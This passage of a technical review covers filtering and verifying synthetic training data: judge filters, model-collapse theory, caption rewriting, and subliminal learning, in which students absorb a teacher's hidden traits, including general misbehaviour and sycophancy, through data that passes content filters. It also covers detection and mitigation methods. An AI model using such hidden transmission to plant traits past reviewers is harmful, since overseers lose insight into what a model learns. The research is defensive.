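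Of the 100 checked failures, the judges kept 35 pairs, and 30 of those were real model errors, for a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 66.7%. They rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers had used the same 100 pairs to calibrate the judges. In a later check of 200 training answers built from verified pairs, 10 contained a false statement.

The team then trained copies of the model for the same number of updates, each on 12,000 pairs mixed with the same general instructions. One set contained verified failures and another contained unverified failures. A third contained pairs that the judges had approved, chosen regardless of whether the model failed them.

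The first of the two main tests consisted of verified failures about images that were not in the training data. The second had 747 pairs drawn regardless of whether the model failed them. A researcher labelled these pairs from the images without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

| Test | Original model | Unverified failures | Verified failures | Verified random pairs |
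|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out failures | 10.0% | 76.0% | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Independent pairs | 87.4% | 80.8% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| – positions | 66.7% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| – negations | 88.7% | 37.8% | 79.7% | – |
| – negations about absent objects | 88.0% | 4.0% | 65.9% | – |

Training on unverified failures made the model worse overall, while training on verified ones made it better. The 11.6-percentage-point gap on the independent pairs is strong evidence for filtering, because the two training sets were the same size and the judges were not used to label the test.

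Choosing failures mattered much less than checking the labels. Verified random pairs did almost as well as verified failures on the independent test, although that result comes from a single training run. Random pairs also required less judging. To find about 15,000 usable pairs, the judges had to examine 45,430 failures but only 20,695 random pairs.

### Why the usual test missed the damage

Most of the harm from unverified data came from a shortcut on negations. The correct answer to "Is there no dog?" is no if the photo contains a dog and yes if it doesn't. In the verified training set, 94% of the negation pairs were about objects that were present, so a model could usually be right by answering no to any question with a negation.

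The held-out failures had the same imbalance, with 281 of 300 negation pairs about objects that were present. A simple classifier that read only the questions got 93.7% of these pairs right, but 50% of the independent pairs, half of which were about absent objects.

Both trained models learned this shortcut to some extent, but the unverified one relied on it far more. Replacing every photo with a black image raised the unverified model's accuracy on held-out negations by 6 percentage points on average and lowered the verified model's by 25. A likely explanation is that wrong labels made the photo an unreliable guide to the expected answer, while the wording remained reliable.

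A test made up of past failures also can't show much damage, because the original model already gets nearly all of it wrong. The problem didn't show up on the five public tests used during development either, as the unverified model scored within 0.7 points of the verified one on each.

Verification did not prevent every loss in accuracy. Accuracy on negations about absent objects fell from 88.0% to 65.9%, because the judges checked whether each label was right but not whether the dataset was balanced. On a separate set of photos showing one object under another, the share of photos for which the model answered both yes-or-no questions correctly fell from 84.5% to 26.4%, although it made no mistakes when it had to choose the right caption for the same photos.

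The verified model also got worse at comparing two images. Its accuracy on pairs of opposite captions fell from 74.3% to 49.6%, apparently because it had begun to answer in a word or two instead of describing the images first. Training on the general instructions alone caused the same drop, so the filter did not cause it. Asking the model to describe both images recovered 10.7 points on average.

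Qi and Wang repaired only one model, and one person labelled the independent test. The spatial gains also depended partly on how the questions were worded. When the questions were paraphrased, accuracy on positions fell from 96.8% to 87.3%, still well above the original model's 62.0%.

### What filters remove along with the errors

A stricter filter leaves less variety. When Wang and colleagues kept only the top 15% of captions instead of 30%, the average score on questions about images fell from 31.3 to 28.3. (The paper reports 29.3, but its five scores average 28.3.) DFN also did slightly worse at 15%. Both comparisons used the same number of training tokens, so repeating a narrower set of good captions was less useful than adding somewhat weaker ones.

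Model-based judges are especially likely to filter out hard examples, because these are hard for the judges too. Qi and Wang's judges rejected 15 of the 45 real model errors. In 12 of those cases, the judges contradicted a correct label and so removed the kind of example the project was trying to collect.

Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in *Instruction Mining From Images*. They generated questions and answers for up to 5,000 images from each of many collections, scored them with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and kept the 10,000 with the highest scores. Three collections of questions about everyday photographs supplied 3,954 of these. The chart collection DVQA supplied 52, and the financial collection FinQA supplied 61.

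The team suggests that the generator wrote worse questions for complex images, so the reward model rejected them. That may be right, but the team didn't test it. The reward model is built on DeBERTa, a text model, and may give lower scores to text about charts even when the text is correct. Labelling 100 rejected chart questions would help distinguish the two explanations. A separate quota for each collection would keep charts in the dataset in either case, though it could also bring back bad questions.

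Filters also shift a dataset towards the kinds of examples they score highly. The CLIP model trained on UniFilter's top 30% was better than the one trained on DFN's selection at finding the caption for an image and vice versa (27.9 against 25.9), but much worse at naming pet breeds (38.0% against 52.5%). Wang and colleagues suspect that DFN's own training data contained many breed names, which would have led it to give higher scores to captions that mention them. A developer should therefore compare filters on the tasks the final model has to perform.

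### Training a model on its own output

These effects can build up when a model learns from text or images it generated. Without filtering, repeated rounds of such training often make the model worse, which is called model collapse. Researchers have worked out how good a filter, or verifier, has to be to prevent it.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for the simplest case, in which every example has one of two labels. Suppose the generator gets a share *p* of labels wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. It then keeps (1 − *p*)φ right labels and *p*ψ wrong ones for every original example. The right ones are in the majority if

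*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a model trained on the kept examples is always right if *p*, the share of wrong labels before filtering, is below the limit, and always wrong if it is above. The limit is 50% without a filter or with a random one. A judge that removes 71% of bad records and 10% of good ones (ψ = 0.29, φ = 0.90) raises it to 76%.

The result assumes that wrong labels are scattered at random, but real errors cluster. Suppose a dataset has 900 ordinary questions with 2% wrong labels and 100 negated questions with 60% wrong labels. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by 922 to 78, yet a model could still learn the wrong rule for negation. A developer should therefore check that right labels outnumber wrong ones within each important type of record.

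Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on predicting the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how it stretches space. The generator's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%. The model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it, so an outside verifier could help select better answers.

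A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The team then tried verifiers that kept every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model beat the generator when the verifier kept less than about 54% of the wrong answers. At that threshold, the dataset still contained about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The condition for two labels was therefore too strict here, probably because many "wrong" answers were close to the truth: 67% of the generator's answers were within 2% of it.

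More filtered data does not always make the model better if the verifier is weak. In one simulation, a model trained on about 10,000 examples chosen by a weak verifier beat models trained on larger sets chosen the same way.

A stricter threshold can also make the trained model worse, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum. Their verifier accepts an answer if it is within a distance δ of the truth. When δ is small, halving it roughly halves the number of accepted examples. If training updates only some of the model's parameters, tightening the threshold can first lower the error and then raise it.

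The threshold also changes which questions stay in the training data. Suppose the right answer is 10, the model usually predicts 12, and the verifier accepts anything from 9.5 to 10.5. If the model's answers hardly vary, none will be accepted, and it will train only on questions it already answers well. If they vary by 2 or so, some will be close enough to 10 to be accepted, and the model will learn something new from them. Sheen and Zhou show that a moderate amount of randomness can therefore reduce the error, while too much increases it. They compare this randomness to the temperature setting of a language model.

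### Drifting towards the verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when the cycle of generating, filtering and retraining repeats many times. In their version of linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the right parameters, θ<sub>c</sub>, and accepts examples that are roughly consistent with it. If θ<sub>k</sub> is the model after *k* rounds, they prove that

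E‖θ<sub>k</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² ≤ ρ<sup>2*k*</sup> E‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² + sampling error,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks every round, and the sampling error also vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and the model starts at 13. If each round halves the distance to 9, the model moves to 11, 10, 9.5 and 9.25. Its error falls from 3 to 1 and then to 0, but then rises to 0.5 and 0.75 as it approaches 1. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

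Filtering with a flawed verifier can improve a model at first and make it worse later. A developer who retrains a model repeatedly should test it after each round on data that the verifier did not select, and stop retraining when the score no longer improves.

Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in an image generator that learned handwritten digits from only 500 real examples. Their verifiers, trained on up to 60,000 real images, scored how realistic each generated digit looked, and the team kept the top 10%. They measured the generator's quality by FID, which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones. After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Weaker verifiers stopped helping earlier or made the generator worse, and retraining without a verifier made it much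 worse.

The good result depended on a verifier trained on 120 times as much real data as the generator. The team also chose the top 10% separately for each digit, because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated. They think the verifier still rejected too many unusual handwriting styles, which would help explain why progress stopped.

In a language test, a small model's news summaries scored higher over several rounds and then levelled off. The verifier scored summaries by word overlap with human-written ones, and the team evaluated the model with the same measure. The gain may therefore reflect closer imitation of the human wording more than better summaries. Feng and colleagues' best summarisation result has the same weakness.

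### Rewriting bad examples instead of removing them

When a good photograph has a poor caption, a filter that removes the pair discards both. Huang and colleagues' model, AITQE, scores each image-caption pair and, if the score is low, rewrites the caption with as few changes as possible. For its training data, GPT-4o scored 260,000 web pairs, then wrote better captions for low-scoring pairs and worse ones for high-scoring pairs.

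The team tested AITQE as a filter and as a rewriter on the same pool of 2 million pairs. One of the eight tests, TextCaps, scores a model's captions by how closely their wording resembles human captions. Its scores varied much more than those of the other tests, so the last column leaves it out.

| Pairs used for training | Number | Average, eight tests | Average, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 256,000 | 58.0 | 62.4 |
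| Highest-scoring | 256,000 | 65.2 | 64.7 |
| Random, poor captions rewritten | 256,000 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Random | 558,000 | 60.1 | 63.3 |
| Highest-scoring | 558,000 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Random, poor captions rewritten | 558,000 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Whole pool | 2 million | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Whole pool, poor captions rewritten | 2 million | 65.3 | 63.7 |

Filtered data beat random data by an average of 7.2 points across eight tests at the smaller size, but by only 1.8 at the larger one. Huang and colleagues conclude that keeping more pairs let in worse ones. Without TextCaps, however, the gains are 2.2 and 1.4 points, and the two filtered sets score the same, so keeping more than twice as many pairs did no measurable harm on the other seven tests.

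Rewriting gained at least 4 points at every size on all eight tests. Without TextCaps, however, its effect in the table ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.8, and the gain reached 1.5 with a larger pool of 12 million pairs. Identical runs can differ by 0.7 points, so the case for rewriting rests mostly on caption style. Filtering did at least as well with an eighth of the training pairs.

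Style also explains why replacing every caption can lower the average score. When another model, ShareCaptioner, wrote long new captions for all 558,000 random pairs, the average over eight tests fell from 60.1 to 58.2. The drop came from one test, and the average over the other seven rose slightly, from 63.3 to 63.6.

Rewriting captions makes the most sense when images are scarce or when filtering would remove most examples of one subject. The new captions have to go through the same checks as any other machine-written caption, preferably with a judge that didn't write them.

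Dropping disputed pairs was better than reversing their yes-or-no labels, because the judges were sometimes wrong and millions of other candidate pairs were available. In Qi and Wang's check, the judges contradicted the stored label on 57 pairs. Of these, 35 had a wrong label, 12 had a correct label and 10 were ambiguous. Replacing the labels with the judges' answers would have corrected at most 61% of these pairs and introduced errors into at least 21%.

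## What can pass through a filter that reads every example?

Most filters score one record at a time. That works if every problem that would harm the trained model is visible in a single record, but some problems exist only in the dataset as a whole. For example, Qi and Wang's judges checked labels one by one, so they could not catch the imbalance that led the model to learn its shortcut on negations.

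Other patterns are too faint to notice in any one record. Suppose a model that writes lists of random numbers starts 12% of them with a 7, while an ordinary model does so for 10%. No one could tell from a single list which model wrote it. But in 10,000 lists, about 1,200 would start with a 7 instead of 1,000, a gap of almost seven standard deviations. Training draws on all the examples, so a model can learn from a pattern that a judge reading them one by one would miss.

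The clearest example is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of the teacher model that generated its training data, even though the data never mentions the trait.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
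2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student in many different ways for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment, students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Animal preferences also passed through computer code. Teachers fine-tuned to behave badly in general passed on this behavior through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations.

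Cloud and colleagues also looked for the trait in the data, but model judges could not identify it, and neither could a model given hundreds or thousands of the lists in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced the effect, which suggests it depended on the order of the numbers and not just on which ones the teacher favoured. Students built on a different base model (the pretrained model that developers start from) did not pick up the trait.

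The team proved a theorem that helps explain this. According to *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem states that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data is about.

A model with two weights illustrates the idea. Its output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and the teacher and student both start with each weight at 1. Fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights to 1.2 and 0.9. For the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 2.1 and the student 2.0. Raising both of the student's weights by 0.05 makes the outputs equal. It also reduces the squared distance between the two sets of weights from 0.050 to 0.045, even though the teacher's output for this input shows only the sum of its weights.

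In a large network, the argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. It doesn't show how far the student will move, or whether anyone would notice the trait.

### Paraphrases that kept their meaning

Few training sets consist of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary English in March 2026. They used a system prompt to give the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, a love of a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as software updates. GPT-4o mini scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning, from 0 to 1. The team kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words linked to the animal. Control students trained on paraphrases from the same model without the system prompt.

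The table shows how much more often the teacher's students chose its favourite animal than the control students did, in percentage points.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

For the last column, the teacher paraphrased statements such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. Its students still came to prefer dolphins, while the control students' preference hardly changed.

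The filter seems to have worked. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The researchers found that the teacher had softened or reversed the meaning in 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases of attacks on dolphins. But no one checked a random sample by hand, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. The study also covered only one model and only animal preferences.

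### Does the effect depend on the training method?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of fine-tuning with less memory. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (α/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. In Nief and colleagues' tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

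*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) overturned part of this. It tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank, and the effect then fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. LoRA strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it, since full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when the student had far more data.

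Adding new lists strengthened the preference more than repeating old ones, so a larger dataset from the same teacher can pass on more of the trait.

Nief and colleagues also found that students often show the trait only in a context similar to their training, and this finding has held up better. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Similarly, Egan and colleagues found that students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed the trait more when the test question also asked for reasoning.

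Results for Llama models conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, saw very little in two Llama models until they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe (August 2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reported that Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 lists and the other two teams on 10,000, which may explain some of the difference.

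Hadley and Gultepe also asked why a model's love of an animal would change the numbers it writes. The link could be meaningful (for example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives), or it could come from accidental connections among the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. The effect grew 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama, which favours the accidental explanation. They ran only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't settle the cause. If the links are accidental, searching the data for suspicious associations will not find the trait.

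### Teachers and students from different families

Using a generator from another model family should help if the effect depends on a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), using small models whose training history is public. For each pairing of teacher and student models, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

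| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four results are statistically significant, so the effect does not require a shared base model, but it was usually small without one. The largest effects between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

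Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number came first in a list. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but 5% to 36% in OLMo. For some models, a simple count over the whole dataset might therefore reveal that something is unusual.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work in which this happened even after a judge had removed answers that hinted at the trait. Later analysis found traces of the trait that people and model judges could often spot, so a better content filter might have caught them.

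A filter can also introduce a trait by choosing which records to keep. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to score 740,000 existing pairs of answers, none of which it had written. Each pair had one answer marked as better, and the score measured how much an instruction to flatter the user increased the model's preference for that answer. Five models, four of them unrelated to the scorer, were more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs after training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs than after training on random pairs.

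### Searching the whole dataset

Since the pattern lies in the dataset as a whole, newer detection methods examine many examples together. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt that best explains the data. If *x* is a request and *y* the teacher's reply, they look for the prompt *s* that minimises the average of

−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*).

In theory, with unlimited data, the teacher's actual prompt gives the lowest value. SALVE first optimises a string of numbers that stands in for the prompt. It then has the model put that string into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered prompt named the correct animal. Seven established methods never recovered the animal, and the method SALVE builds on recovered it 7 times.

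SALVE even worked on data that had not changed the student's behaviour. When the researchers mixed in harmless lists, SALVE named the animal whenever the mixture still affected the student. It was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a direct change to the teacher's internal activity. On the selected answer pairs, some runs produced only generic prompts. SALVE also requires access to a model's weights, which most commercial APIs don't provide.

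Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher. It fine-tunes one base model on each dataset separately and compares the weight changes. A trait should appear in every change to about the same degree, while skills such as coding should vary. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as proportional to *S*<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how the changes vary.

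Suppose three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along a trait direction and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1. Dividing each average by the variance of its three values reverses the order, giving 150 for the trait and 0.47 for the skill.

With data from ten tasks, removing this direction eliminated the animal preference with little effect on task performance. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which lets a developer discover a trait without knowing what to look for. However, the method returns a direction even when there is no trait. Egan and colleagues tested it on only one model, and all ten datasets were generated with the same system prompt.

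Developers can also show a strong model a sample of the data and ask what a model trained on it might learn, which can help with some datasets. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a frontier model correctly predicted the side effects of ordinary-looking datasets in 86% of trials, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing.

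### Keeping records of where data came from

Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking the source of data and testing the generator directly may work where content filters fail, though they tested neither. A useful record would list the generator's exact version, its base model, any further fine-tuning and the system prompt. The base model matters because two products with different names may both be fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The record should also name the judge and its instructions, since the judge's choice of examples can also pass on a trait. This information also helps developers avoid pairing a generator with a closely related judge.

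If a generator turns out to have a fault, the developer can use these records to find and replace everything it generated. STIFLE also depends on these records, because using it requires knowing which datasets share a teacher.

Using a generator from another model family is a sensible precaution when one of similar quality is available. It matters most for projects that train a model on its own output, because the teacher and student are then as closely related as possible.

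Changing the training method is less dependable. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student early in training for giving different token probabilities from the original model. Across five models trained on number lists, the penalty cut the average rise in the preference from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. On worked maths problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 to 0.9 points while keeping nearly all of the accuracy gain. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data was unreliable.

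Feng and colleagues, however, found that penalizing changes to the weights made the effect stronger. The two kinds of penalty work differently, which may explain the conflict, but in one of their experiments a stronger penalty on drift in the model's outputs also increased the effect. Developers who use such a penalty should check the result on the trained model.

### Testing the trained model

A developer can test the generator with the pipeline's system prompt before using it. The trained model needs its own tests, preferably against a control model trained on the same amount of data from a neutral generator. These tests should include the system prompts used in training and in the finished product, because a trait can be strong with one prompt and almost absent with another.

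Direct questions can miss a trait that a student has picked up. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests. The trait may also shift to a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers 30 colour preferences, found that a student's preference for a related colour could rise more than its preference for the teacher's colour.

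Tests of image-text models should include pictures even if the training data had none. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a VLM only on number lists, then used them to interpret prompts for an image generator. The student of a cat-loving teacher increased the share of cat pictures for the prompt "My favorite cute creature" by 8.9 percentage points. Preferences for colours and art styles barely affected the pictures. Students of a teacher told to hate cats also produced more cat pictures, so developers should check how often a subject appears as well as whether the model seems to like it.
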